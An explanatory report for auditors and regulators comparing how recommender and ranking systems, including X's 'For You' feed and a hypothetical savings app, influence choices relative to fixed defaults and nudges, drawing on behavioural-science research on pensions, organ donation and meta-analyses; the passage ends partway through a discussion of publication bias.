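# How algorithms that select and order options influence users, compared with fixed defaults and nudges

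## Defaults, nudges and algorithmic ranking: what is being compared

Recommender systems, search engines, shopping sites and AI assistants determine which options people see, in what order and in what words. Their operators usually tune them to maximise something measurable, such as clicks, viewing time or sales. Designers of forms, menus and shop floors influenced choices by arranging options long before this software existed, and behavioural scientists have studied those fixed arrangements closely. Auditors and regulators can use the findings as a benchmark for the newer systems, but the comparison requires careful use of terms because a preselected box on a form is like a personalised feed in some respects and very different in others.

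### Choice architecture, defaults and nudges

Choice architecture is the arrangement and presentation of options to someone making a choice. Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012), in *Choice Architecture*, call whoever creates it a choice architect. The standard example is a school cafeteria, where the director of food services has to put the food somewhere, and what the children eat depends partly on where she puts it. In *Nudge*, the book that made the idea popular, Thaler and Sunstein (2008) describe a director who raises or lowers consumption of many items by as much as 25 per cent just by moving them. The director and her experiment are imaginary, so the figure is an illustration, not empirical evidence.

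A default is the option a person gets by doing nothing. A new phone arrives with a ringtone and a set number of rings before voicemail, and many owners never change either. Office printers can be set to print on both sides of the paper by default, and Thaler and colleagues report that the city of Tulsa expected this setting to save it more than $41,000 a year. Defaults are hard to avoid, since something has to happen when the chooser does nothing. The partial exception is required choice, where a form starts with every box empty and the person cannot continue without ticking one.

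A nudge is a feature of choice architecture that predictably alters people's behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. Thaler and Sunstein say it must also be "easy and cheap to avoid". Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but a ban on junk food isn't, because it removes an option. Most defaults are nudges too, but not those that are hard to change, such as automatic renewal of a subscription that takes a letter and two phone calls to cancel.

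Thaler and Sunstein also insist that no design is neutral. Jakubek's law thesis, *The Legal Uncertainty of the Regulatory Regime Governing Online Choice Architecture* (2026), likewise argues that every website inevitably steers its users to some degree. An assessor can therefore compare a ranking only with another arrangement, such as a random or chronological order, and the size of the influence will depend on which one the assessor picks.

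### A savings app in two versions

A recommender system is software that selects items from a larger stock and orders them for a particular user. It predicts how that user will respond to each item and sorts the items by a quantity its operator wants to maximise.

A hypothetical savings app offers three funds, A, B and C. In version one, the sign-up screen shows all three with Fund A already ticked for everyone, so a user who just presses "continue" gets Fund A. In version two, nothing is ticked, and the software orders the funds for each user, updating the order as the user taps, reads, invests or leaves. Version two also has a default, since a user who does nothing stays uninvested, but that default is not the fund listed first.

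| Feature | Version one: Fund A preselected | Version two: funds ranked for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the arrangement | A designer | Staff choose the objective and the data; software sets the order |
| Same for all users | Yes | No; three funds allow six orders |
| Changes with behaviour | Only when the designer changes it | Yes, as responses come in |
| Purpose | Whatever the designer intended, from helping savers to selling Fund A | A measured quantity, such as investments made or fees earned |
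| Open to outside inspection | Largely; anyone can see the tick, though not the reason for it | In part; each account shows one order, and the model is usually secret |
| Result of opting out | The user picks another fund and the matter ends | Skipping the top fund becomes data for the next order |

The purpose behind an ordering needs the most attention. Thaler and Sunstein give their cafeteria director five ways to arrange the food: for the students' overall benefit, at random, to match what they would choose on their own, to favour the suppliers who pay the largest bribes, or for profit. A company that ranks options has much the same choices, though suppliers can legally pay it for sponsored placement. Many recommender systems aim at something close to matching what people would choose on their own. Thaler and Sunstein object that the students' choices depend on the order of the food,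 so the director has no order-free choice to match. The savings app has the same problem if its software learns from taps, because users made those taps on a list the app had already ordered.

The main argument for version two is that users differ. Suppose Fund A suits 70 of every 100 savers, and one of the other funds suits each of the remaining 30. Preselecting Fund A is right for only 70 of them, while a ranking with good predictions could put the right fund first for 85 or 90, provided the company ranks by suitability. If it ranks by expected fees, the most expensive fund goes to the top for anyone who looks likely to buy it, and the same 100 savers may end up worse served than they were by the default. More accurate prediction would not help them, because the software would be predicting fees rather than suitability.

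### The hypernudge

In *‘Hypernudge’*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016) uses that name for software that guides a person's decision but leaves the person to make it. She includes search rankings and product recommendations, but not software that makes the decision itself, as in automated lending. A searcher can look through hundreds of thousands of results but usually visits only those on the first page or two, so whoever sets the order has considerable influence over where people go.

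Yeung's main comparison is between a speed hump and the navigation in Google Maps. She describes regulation as a loop of gathering information, setting a standard and changing behaviour. The engineers who build a hump set the standard once, and the hump then slows an ambulance as much as any other vehicle. In the navigation app, all three parts run continuously. The app receives data on the car's position and on traffic, recalculates the route and gives the driver a new instruction. A driver can defy either the hump or the app, but the app responds to an ignored instruction by giving another.

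Yeung says the loop runs in three directions, and version two of the savings app shows all three. First, the software revises a user's screen as their behaviour and circumstances change, so a saver who opens the page on Fund C twice may find it higher next time. Second, the company receives the data and can store them and use them for other purposes. Third, the software adjusts each screen in response to trends across the whole population. If thousands of savers abandon Fund B after a bad month, it may drop on the screen of someone who has never looked at it. A hypernudge is a nudge that draws on data about the user, differs from person to person and keeps updating.

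Yeung calls the result "nimble, unobtrusive and highly potent". The first two adjectives describe the design, but potency is a claim about effects. She supports it by pointing to how the systems work and how far they reach, since one change at Facebook can affect millions of people at once. Wide reach does not show that the effect on each person is strong. A change that alters the behaviour of one user in a thousand affects 100,000 people on a service with 100 million users, even though its influence on each user is weak. Only an experiment can settle whether personalised, updating arrangements also influence the individual more than a fixed one would.

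In *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge* (2022), the economist Stuart Mills accepts the term but redefines hypernudges as "systems of nudges which change over time and in response to feedback". On this account, a hypernudge is an arrangement of many ordinary nudges rather than a new type of nudge.

Mills reaches this conclusion by examining each supposed mark of a hypernudge. Personalisation does not separate hypernudges from ordinary nudges, because people can personalise a nudge with very little technology. He cites a programme that used a short script and the schools' existing messaging system to text American high-school students applying for financial aid. Students who had not begun the form got a message telling them to start, and those halfway through got one telling them to finish. Secrecy does not separate the two either, since several experiments have found that ordinary nudges still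 work when people know about them, though Mills knew of no experiment that had tested this with a hypernudge. The remaining differences are the speed of the response to feedback and the range of data used. The text messages changed at set intervals and only with the student's own progress, whereas the navigation app responds at once and takes account of everybody else on the road.

Mills concludes that hypernudges are harder to opt out of than fixed nudges. A driver who speeds over a hump is done with it, but one who ignores a navigation app gets a new instruction at the next junction. Mills calls this the burden of avoidance, and he quotes the philosopher Marjolein Lanzing's view that the only way out of a hypernudge is to quit the service. He adds two other burdens: users struggle to understand why they see what they see, and they serve as test subjects because the software learns by trying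 things out. In the savings app, some people will see Fund B first mainly so that the company can see how they respond.

Lanzing's point depends on how companies have built particular services, and they could build them differently. The savings app could include a switch that permanently lists the funds in alphabetical order. An assessor should look for such a switch before concluding that users can avoid the ranking only by leaving the app.

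Mills's definition also leaves some cases unclear. Read literally, it covers defaults that a pension provider reviews every January, since these change over time and in response to feedback. He excludes such cases on the basis of speed but sets no threshold, so it is unclear whether a ranking that engineers update overnight qualifies. The standard examples are disputed too. He notes that other writers treat satellite navigation as an ordinary nudge, and he doubts that a speed hump is a nudge at all, because it can damage a car.

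### Software as the choice architect

If software sets the order on each screen, it is natural to ask whether the software has become the choice architect. The argument that it has runs as follows. A choice architect, at bottom, picks one arrangement from a set of possible arrangements. The pick is the one that looks most likely to achieve some objective, and a competent architect revises it when results come in. Software can do each of these things. Mills writes the task as

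p(outcome) = f(a, b, c, … N)

where the letters stand for whatever inputs bear on the outcome, including the arrangement itself and the data on the user. For one user of the savings app, the software might estimate a 20 per cent chance of an investment if Fund A comes first and a 26 per cent chance if Fund C does, and so put Fund C first. Nobody at the company picked that order, and possibly nobody there could explain it. Writers on the subject call such a system an autonomous choice architect.

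The argument is sound, but it covers only the last step. People at the company chose investments, rather than savers' returns, as the outcome to increase. They also decided what data to collect, which parts of the screen the software may alter, and whether to use such software for savings at all. A designer who preselects Fund A is absent too when the user signs up. An assessor can find the evidence about version one in the screen and the designer's reasons for it, but most of the evidence about version two is in the objective, the data and the limits that staff placed on the software.

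### Whether a ranking counts as a nudge

Researchers often treat recommendations as nudges without much argument, but Jesse and Jannach (2020) are more careful in *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems*. Using an earlier classification, they describe the order of a recommendation list as a "positioning" nudge and the decision to show only part of the catalogue as a "hiding" nudge. They note that some systems filter out certain options entirely for certain users, which would violate the freedom of choice that is part of the usual definition of a nudge.

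Version two of the app meets the easier conditions of Thaler and Sunstein's test. The order of the funds is a feature of choice architecture, the company uses it because it shifts behaviour predictably, and it does not change the price of any fund. An app that also gave some users a discount on Fund B would be changing incentives. It is harder to judge whether the app meets the two remaining conditions, that the arrangement forbids nothing and that people can avoid it easily and cheaply.

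When an app shows all three funds on one screen, users can easily choose any of them. Suppose it instead shows two funds and a link reading "see all". Fund C is still available, but users have to suspect that there is something to find and tap the link. If the app then removes the link and shows Fund C only to users who type its exact name into a search box, a user who has never heard of Fund C cannot choose it. Thaler and Sunstein discuss a milder case in a footnote, where putting candy in an obscure place makes it harder to choose but counts as a nudge only if the added difficulty is small. By that standard, showing Fund C only to users who search for its exact name is not a nudge, even though every fund is still formally on offer.

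Large catalogues are closer to the last design than to the first. Yeung cites a 2015 account of Facebook's News Feed in which the average user had access to about 1,500 posts a day and looked at 300. Users could still read the other 1,200 by visiting each friend's page, but few people would call that easy. No fixed line separates a little effort from a lot, but an assessor can count the steps to an omitted option and find out how many users ever take them.

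There is also disagreement about whether a nudge must be meant to benefit the chooser. Jesse and Jannach note that on a strict reading it must, so an airline site that steers customers towards extras they do not need is not nudging them. The one-sentence definition in *Nudge* contains no such condition, however. The requirement comes from libertarian paternalism, the policy programme that Thaler and Sunstein attach to nudging, and with Balz they write of malevolent nudgers and self-serving defaults. Keeping purpose out of the definition is more useful, because an assessor can then classify an arrangement without first deciding whether it helps people.

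Whether or not ranking counts as a nudge, the label "nudge" gives little indication of how strongly something influences users. Of the 87 nudging mechanisms that Jesse and Jannach collected from the literature, only 23 came with an explicit psychological explanation of why they should work. "Choice architecture" is the safer term for what ranking systems do. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) applies it to these systems because they govern which options users see and how those options appear.

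### A difference of degree

In practice, many designs fall between the two versions in the table above. Designers have long adjusted fixed arrangements by trial. Staff at Schiphol Airport in Amsterdam etched the image of a fly into the urinals, ran trials, and found 80 per cent less spillage. Chicago painted lines across a dangerous bend on Lake Shore Drive to make drivers feel they were speeding up. City engineers counted 36 per cent fewer crashes over six months than in the same months a year earlier, and the city then added flashing beacons and more signs. This was a feedback loop run by people, with a cycle of half a year. Online, the cycle is much shorter. The Competition and Markets Authority, the British competition and consumer regulator, points out in *Online choice architecture* (2022) that businesses design every part of a site or app and can personalise and optimise all of it.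 A business may well have chosen the ticked box in version one through an experiment that compared ticking A, B and C.

Rankings are often fixed, as in an alphabetical list or the wheel on which a paint shop displays its colours. Engineers first ranked News Feed posts by assigning points to their features, more or less by judgement, before machine learning took over. According to Yeung, people still changed the algorithm two or three times a week after that, so neither stage was wholly manual or wholly automatic.

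Nudges have meanwhile become more adaptive. Beermann (2025), in *The Three Waves of Digital Nudging*, traces how they developed from simple static interventions to highly personalised ones that adapt as people use them. *Designing Adaptive Digital Nudging Systems with LLM-Driven Reasoning* (2026) sets out requirements for software that would use a language model to fit the nudge to the user's current state, drawing on 68 nudging strategies. Such a system would be both a nudge in Thaler and Sunstein's sense and a hypernudge in Yeung's.

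It helps to separate two things that the contrast between "defaults" and "algorithms" runs together. One is the form of the arrangement, a preselected option or an ordered list. The other is whether it stays fixed or adapts. The CMA's taxonomy of 21 online practices, which the OECD has published, keeps them apart: defaults and ranking stand side by side under "choice structure", while personalisation is an entry of its own under "choice pressure". Either form can be fixed or adaptive, which gives the savings app four possible versions:

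| | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| **Preselected fund** | Fund A ticked for everyone (version one) | The fund that the software predicts for each user, already ticked |
| **Ordered list** | A, B, C for everyone | A separate, changing order for each user (version two) |

Versions one and two sit in opposite corners, so they differ in both respects. If 60 per cent of users take Fund A in version one and 35 per cent in version two, the gap may come from the tick, the personalisation or both, and data on those two versions alone cannot separate the effects. Companies seldom volunteer data on the other two corners, and an assessor should ask for it. Autoplay on a video service, where the top-ranked item starts unless the viewer stops it, belongs in the upper right because the ranking has supplied a default.

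### What an assessor has to find out

The order of these questions matters, because most of them need the answer to an earlier one.

1. How does the system select, order and word the options, and what quantity does its operator maximise?
2. How far do ordinary fixed defaults and nudges move choices of this kind?
3. How far do the system's order and selection move choices in a single visit, and compared with which other arrangement?
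4. Does the effect grow, hold or fade over weeks and months of use?
5. Does adapting the arrangement to each user achieve more than the best fixed arrangement would?
6. Has the system changed what its users want, or only what they pick?
7. Where an AI assistant chooses on the user's behalf, what remains for the user to decide?
8. Does the influence amount to manipulation or a loss of autonomy?
9. Which remedies does the law require or allow, and which of them have worked?

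## Tracing how a system picks, orders and frames options

Each time someone opens a screen, a ranking system gathers candidate options, predicts how the user will respond to each one, combines the predictions into a score, arranges the list and presents it. The user's responses then become data for the next round. An assessor has to trace all of these steps, because a company may use the word "algorithm" for only one of them.

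X, formerly Twitter, is the best real example. When it published code for its "For You" feed in January 2026, it was the only major social network to have done so, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). X added the numbers that govern the ranking in August and has revised some of them several times since.

### Gathering the candidates

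X (2026) describes two main sources of posts in the documentation for its May release. A store called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and a model called Phoenix searches posts from other accounts. Phoenix converts the user's history and each post into lists of numbers, then scores each post by multiplying its list with the user's entry by entry and adding up the results. If a user's list is (0.8, 0.2), where the entries roughly track interest in football and cookery, a football post at (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.74 and a recipe at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.26, so the football post is more likely to become a candidate. Real lists are far longer, and their entries rarely have such clear meanings.

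Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked or muted accounts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code, reports that X narrows a few thousand candidates to 50 posts after scoring and shows 35. The extra 15 allow for a final round of checks that removes spam and posts that break the rules. X skips 26 of these checks when the user follows the author, so it can show a post to the author's followers and withhold it from everyone else.

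An assessor who studies only the scoring formula will miss posts that never become candidates, because those posts are never scored. Similarly, if the company behind the savings app decided not to sell a cheaper Fund D, an assessor who studies only how the app orders its funds will miss it, because no ordering will include it.

### Predicting responses and adding them up

For each remaining post, X's model estimates how likely this user is to take each of a range of actions. The May documentation lists 15, including liking, replying, following the author, tapping "not interested" and reporting the post. The August code has about 60 predictions, by the count in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

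score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of the action)

*X published the real rules of reach* (2026) lists the August weights. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, gives newer ones from the release of early December. A selection shows how little most of them moved:

| Predicted action | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 | 20 |
| Replying to an original post, where user and author follow each other | 20 | 20 |
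| Sending the post in a direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 | 4 |
| Liking | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Clicking | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Reporting | −234 | −234 |

Suppose the model gives a post a 10 per cent chance of a like, a 0.1 per cent chance of a copied link and a 0.2 per cent chance of "not interested". With the December weights, these contribute 0.071, 0.020 and −0.111. The small chance of "not interested" outweighs the much larger chance of a like, making the total about −0.02. X's software places posts with negative totals below all the others.

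The formula multiplies these weights by the predicted probabilities that one viewer will take each action, not by the number of likes or reports a post has already received. The widely shared claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which came from dividing 234 by 0.5, is therefore wrong. According to a comment in the code, the weights also allow for how common each action is. People copy links far less often than they like posts, so copying needs a large weight to affect the score at all, and the size of a weight doesn't show how much X values an action.

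A simplified version of TikTok's formula, which the *New York Times* published in 2021, had the same form. *Beyond possessive agency* (Mbioh, 2025) reproduces the formula, which adds the weighted chances of a like, a comment and a play to the weighted expected viewing time. Mbioh argues that such systems now predict behaviour with negligible error. Ranking does not require that much accuracy, because a system only has to sort options better than the alternative, and it can do so while being wrong about most individual users.

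X's documentation says the company has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature", meaning that the model learns which posts are relevant from users' past engagement. The weights, however, are constants in a configuration file. Mick traces the one for "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. The first two changes are increases of exactly 10 per cent in magnitude, which suggests that staff adjusted the weight by hand rather than a model learning it.

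### One set of predictions, three orders

The savings app shows how much depends on the objective. Suppose its software makes these predictions for one user, and anyone who buys invests $1,000:

| Fund | Chance of a tap | Chance of purchase once seen | Yearly fee | Expected fee per viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.2% ($2) | 6 cents |
| B | 0.20 | 0.020 | 1.0% ($10) | 20 cents |
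| C | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.5% ($5) | 12.5 cents |

The last column is the chance of purchase multiplied by the fee in dollars. If the company ranks the funds by taps, the order is B, A, C. Ranking by purchases gives A, C, B, and ranking by expected fees gives B, C, A. Fund B comes first when the objective is taps or fees and last when it is purchases, although the software's predictions of behaviour are the same in all three cases. None of the three objectives measures whether a fund suits the saver.

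Most companies combine several predictions, as X does, and the weights on those predictions determine the order. If a tap counts for 1 and a purchase for w, Fund A scores 0.10 + 0.030w and Fund B scores 0.20 + 0.020w. When w is below 10, Fund B leads and the order is the same as for taps alone. Between 10 and 30, the order is A, B, C, which none of the single objectives produced. Above 30, it is A, C, B. An engineer who raises w from 9 to 11 therefore moves Fund A to the top of this user's screen without changing the predictions.

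### Arranging and presenting the list

Sorting by score would be enough if the value of each option didn't depend on the others shown with it. X's model scores each post independently, so a post's score stays the same whatever else is in the batch. As a result, the scores don't account for whether a user is about to see four posts in a row from the same person.

After calculating each post's weighted sum, X adjusts the scores. When several posts by one author are candidates, the highest-scoring keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5 per cent and the one after that 43.75 per cent, down to a floor of 25 per cent. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. Another procedure balances score against variety among roughly the top 150 posts. Advertising software can then move posts again so that ads appear beside suitable material. An assessor therefore cannot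 reconstruct the feed from the weighted sum alone.

Presentation can also change the order. X can cover a post with a warning that the user has to tap through. The savings app could test a plain listing for Fund C against one with the label "Popular with savers your age". If the label raised the chance of a tap from 0.05 to 0.12, Fund C would move from last place to second in a ranking by taps, with no change to the fund itself. When software picks titles, images and labels by predicted response, it ranks combinations of an option and its presentation, so the assessor needs to know which versions each user could have seen.

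### Exploration and sequencing

A system collects data only on the options it shows. Suppose the savings app has shown Fund B first 1,000 times and sold it 20 times, a rate of 2 per cent. It has shown Fund C first 40 times and sold none. If C's true rate is 2.5 per cent, 40 showings will still produce no sales about 36 per cent of the time. Software that always puts the fund with the best record first would stop showing C first and never collect the data needed to correct the mistake.

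Bandit algorithms deal with this by balancing the use of what the system knows against learning more. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, because a gambler facing several machines has to find the best one while playing. A simple version shows the fund with the best record 90 per cent of the time and a random fund otherwise. A subtler version randomly draws a plausible purchase rate for each fund and shows the fund with the highest draw. Fund C has had only 40 showings, so a wide range of rates is plausible for it, and its draw is sometimes high enough for the system to show it again.

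X reserves some space for exploration. The August code could lift one post to around fifteenth or sixteenth place if it had fewer than 1,000 views and its author had fewer than 1,000 followers. The code also included a bandit algorithm, off by default, for choosing that post. By December the follower limit had risen to 50,000, according to Mick, and early likes helped decide which post was chosen.

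Exploration also helps assessors. Ordinary logs show that people often choose the top item, but the system put it there because it predicted they would choose it. When the system has placed items partly at random and recorded the probability of each placement, an assessor can begin to separate the effect of position from the item's appeal.

Sequencing means choosing the next item by taking the user's later responses into account. Reinforcement learning methods do this by adding the expected value of later steps to the immediate return. Suppose that showing Fund B first earns an expected 20 cents now and brings 40 per cent of users back next week, while showing Fund C first earns 12.5 cents and brings back 70 per cent. If each returning user is worth another 40 cents, B is worth 20 + 16 = 36 cents and C is worth 12.5 + 28 = 40.5 cents. Software that maximises only the immediate return would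 show B first, but software that also counts next week's return would show C.

In this case, planning ahead leads to the cheaper fund. But it can also lead the system to favour whatever makes users more profitable later, including changes in their preferences. X's published formula has no term for later visits, but X's staff may have chosen the weights because they increased return visits in experiments. Readers could not tell this from the formula alone.

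### Learning from the responses

Systems like these adapt at several speeds. X uses a user's recent likes and replies in its next full search for candidate posts, so the feed can change within minutes. The model's parameters change when engineers retrain it on newer records, and staff change the scoring weights every few weeks. If an assessor sees a feed change overnight, any of these could be the cause.

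Retraining can also preserve an arbitrary initial order. If Fund B happens to start at the top of the savings app, it gets extra taps because of its position. A model retrained on those taps may keep it there, and the next batch of data will seem to confirm the choice. Engineers can correct for the effect of position during training, and an assessor should ask whether they did.

### Why behaviour is a poor guide to what people want

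Companies infer what people want from what they do, including their taps, purchases, replies and viewing time. Economists call this inference revealed preference. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show that it can fail even when a platform's only aim is to make its users happy. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

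Their model splits the user into two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive. After each item there is a probability p that it wants another, and then the user carries on without thinking. Only when system 1 loses interest can the forward-looking "system 2" decide whether to leave. System 2 gets an average value v from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. For a user who visits at all, the model gives:

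expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the part with q covers the items that system 2 wanted, and the part with p covers those the user consumed after system 2 had had enough. With v = 2 and W = 1, the results look like this:

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Net value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 10 |
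| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 6 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.909 | 0.90 | 20 | 0 |
| Not moreish, but interesting for longer | 0 | 0.95 | 20 | 20 |

The last two rows both show sessions of 20 items. A platform that records only session length cannot tell them apart, even though users gain 20 units of value in one and nothing in the other. If p rises any further in the third row, a visit leaves the user worse off than not visiting, and the user, acting on system 2, stops opening the app. The platform would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero, which the paper compares to going "cold turkey".

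Moreishness is not always harmful. Kleinberg and colleagues also consider content that becomes more valuable as it becomes more moreish. If its value v rises from 2 towards 3 as its moreishness p rises from 0 towards 1, the user does best at a p of about 0.68, but sessions are longest at about 0.95, where the user again gains nothing. Engagement is therefore a good guide to the user's benefit only up to a p of about 0.68.

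The model shows what can go wrong but does not estimate how often it does. It assumes that users correctly judge what a visit is worth to them, so it leaves out people who keep returning even though the visits leave them worse off. It also treats system 2 preferences as the person's real preferences. That is plausible for someone who regrets an evening of scrolling, but less so for someone whose considered plans bring them no joy.

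There is some evidence that X's ranking departs from what users say they value. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that surveyed 715 users about their values and compared their "For You" feeds with their "Following" feeds, which contain posts from accounts they chose. The "For You" algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's stated values than posts that matched them. Survey answers are also imperfect evidence of what users value, since people may describe the values they would like to have. Even so, the choice of evidence affects what users see. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants in two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, set weights on values such as tradition or achievement, and the resulting feeds differed substantially from those ranked by engagement.

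X's negative weights address part of the problem, because "not interested" is closer to a considered judgement than a click. But they don't lower the ranking of a post that holds people's attention and leaves them worse off without prompting complaints. In the savings app, someone may open Fund B's page every day because they like the fund or because they're worried about it, and a ranking by taps treats both the same.

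### What to ask for

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) recommends that platforms publish their input data, their weights and the measures they use for long-term value to users. An assessor with formal access should ask for more:

- The objective, including the measures that staff use to decide whether a change to the system goes live. These may differ from the ranking formula.
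- The sources of candidates and all the filters, with counts of what each filter removes.
- The weights, multipliers and later adjustments, with the date of every change.
- The predictions set against what users went on to do, and the schedule and data for retraining.
- Logs of what each user saw, in what order and with what wording, along with the candidates that the system left out and the odds it used for any random placement.
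- Records of experiments, including those the company abandoned and any that compared the ranking with a fixed order.

The experiment records are the most valuable because they show both the measured effects on users and what the company knew. If managers at the savings app adopted ranking by expected fees after seeing that it raised the company's income and lowered savers' returns, the test report will show this.

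Published code cannot replace these records. *What's missing*, an inventory of X's August release, notes that X withheld the trained values inside its live model, the advertising auction, the code that builds each user's history and several cutoffs. The December code contained labels for posts that fish for replies, and according to X's description, the ranking ignores predicted replies to those posts. Mick could not confirm that this rule was in force, because the final switch that enables it is not in the public code.

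### What can be inferred from outside

When a company refuses access, researchers can start with its public documents. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* states that after a user reports a post, the system tries to show less content like it, but doesn't specify how much less. Such documents can also be incomplete. Fabbri (2026), in *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act*, found that Facebook's description of its notification system left the main parameters blank until an update in March 2025.

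Comparing two feeds on the same account, as the Stanford study did, shows what a ranking adds to the accounts people follow. Test accounts can reveal more because the tester can change one behaviour at a time. The tester might open 40 identical accounts on the savings app, visit Fund B's page from 20 of them and compare how the app orders funds for the two groups the next day. The time between checks also matters, because X can reuse a pool of scored posts for three minutes, so someone who refreshes every 30 seconds may be sampling the same pool repeatedly.

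An outsider can seldom infer an app's objective from the order alone. The order B, C, A could come from ranking by expected fees or by the fee alone. To distinguish the two, the tester needs an account that behaves like someone who will never buy Fund B. Suppose this behaviour lowers the predicted chance of that purchase from 0.020 to 0.005. B's expected fee falls to 5 cents, so ranking by expected fees now gives C, A, B. Ranking by the fee alone still gives B, C, A, and ranking by purchases would give A, C, B. An unchanged order is weaker evidence than a changed one, because the app's predictions may not have responded to the staged behaviour.

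## What fixed defaults and nudges do to choices

Suppose an experiment shows that ranking the savings app's funds by expected fees raises purchases of Fund B by three percentage points. Whether this is a strong influence depends on what a designer could have achieved with a pre-ticked box or a reminder. Researchers have tested such fixed arrangements for more than twenty years, and the effects have ranged from changing the choices of most people in a study to changing almost nobody's.

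### Pensions and organ donation

American employers offer retirement accounts called 401(k) plans, to which workers contribute a share of their pay. Traditionally, new employees had to sign up, but under automatic enrolment the employer signs them up at a set contribution rate and they can opt out. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) compared employees hired before and after a switch to automatic enrolment and found significantly higher participation in the later group. The default also affected how people saved. Many in the later group kept both the default contribution rate and the default fund, a combination that few earlier employees had chosen.

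Automatic enrolment raises participation more at some employers than at others. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine firms that introduced automatic savings policies between 2005 and 2011. Automatic enrolment raised the share of employees contributing in their fourth month by 72 percentage points at one firm and by about 30 points at another, where more people had been joining unprompted.

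The other classic case is organ donation. In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. When the state's default was not to be a donor, 42 per cent agreed to donate. When the default was to be a donor, 82 per cent did, and when there was no default and people had to choose, 79 per cent did. The donor default raised agreement by 40 percentage points compared with the non-donor default, but by only 3 points compared with no default, a difference too small to be statistically significant. The effect of a default, like that of a ranking, depends on what it is compared with.

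Johnson and Goldstein also compared rates of consent to organ donation across European countries. The rates ran from 4 to 28 per cent where people had to opt in, and from 86 to nearly 100 per cent where the law presumed consent. The higher rates count everyone who did nothing, including people who had never heard of the register. Consent also does not always lead to donation, because families object, doctors hesitate to rely on a default and some organs match no recipient. After allowing for differences in transplant infrastructure, education and religion, Johnson and Goldstein estimated 16.4 donors per million people under presumed consent and 14.1 without it. That is 16 per cent more donors, a valuable gain, but much smaller than the consent rates suggest. A comparison of countries also cannot rule out other causes.

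*Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) concludes that presumed consent is one factor among many and stresses investment in the health services that recover and transplant organs. Explicit registration may matter more than presumed consent. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite figures from New England, where doctors recovered organs from medically suitable brain-dead patients 33 to 44 percentage points more often if the patient had registered. Families may give a patient's choice to register more weight than a failure to opt out.

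### The size of a typical default effect

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.68, or about two thirds of a standard deviation. Where there are two options, Columbia Business School translates this into people choosing the preselected one about 27 per cent more. The figure makes most sense as percentage points. If people are evenly divided overall, an effect of d moves the share choosing an option by roughly

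Φ(d/2) − Φ(−d/2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 0.68 this gives a rise from 37 to 63 per cent, or 27 points. An effect of 0.43 gives 17 points, and one of 0.04 gives less than 2.

Results varied widely across these 58 studies, many of which found no effect or a negative one. White et al. (2021) point to this spread in *The Limits of Defaults*, after quoting behavioural scientists' earlier description of default effects as "powerful and law-like". The usual measure of inconsistency, I², was 98 per cent, which means nearly all the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. The average of 27 points is therefore a poor forecast for any particular default.

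### Why people keep the default

Researchers have proposed three reasons why people keep defaults. Changing a default takes effort, which can include thinking about an unpleasant subject such as one's own death. A default can also look like a recommendation from whoever set it. Finally, people may treat the default as something they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss, and losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size.

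Experimenters separate these causes by removing one and measuring how much of the effect remains. In the online organ-donor study, people could change the default with a single click, so physical effort can explain little of the 40-point gap. Madrian and Shea found that some employees seemed to take the default fund as investment advice, a sign of the implied recommendation. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults work better when people see them as an endorsement or as the status quo.

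The company behind the savings app could run a similar test. It could show one group of users Fund A already ticked, a second group the same tick with a note that a coin toss had picked the fund, and a third group no tick. If 60, 50 and 35 per cent of the groups, respectively, took Fund A, the implied recommendation would account for 10 of the 25 percentage points that the tick added. The other 15 would come from effort, the reference point or inattention. The results would also help with judging a ranking, because people can read the top place in a list as a recommendation, although they don't lose anything they already had by choosing another option.

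### The dispute over the average nudge

Evidence on other nudges is more contested. In 2022 Mertens and three colleagues pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and reported an average effect size of d = 0.43. Two groups of critics replied in the same journal that publication bias had inflated the figure.

Publication bias arises because researchers and journals are more likely to publish positive, statistically significant results. If twenty teams test a useless reminder, one may find an effect by chance, and if only that team publishes, the reminder will appear to work. Small studies make the problem worse because their estimates vary more, so only an exaggerated one reaches significance.

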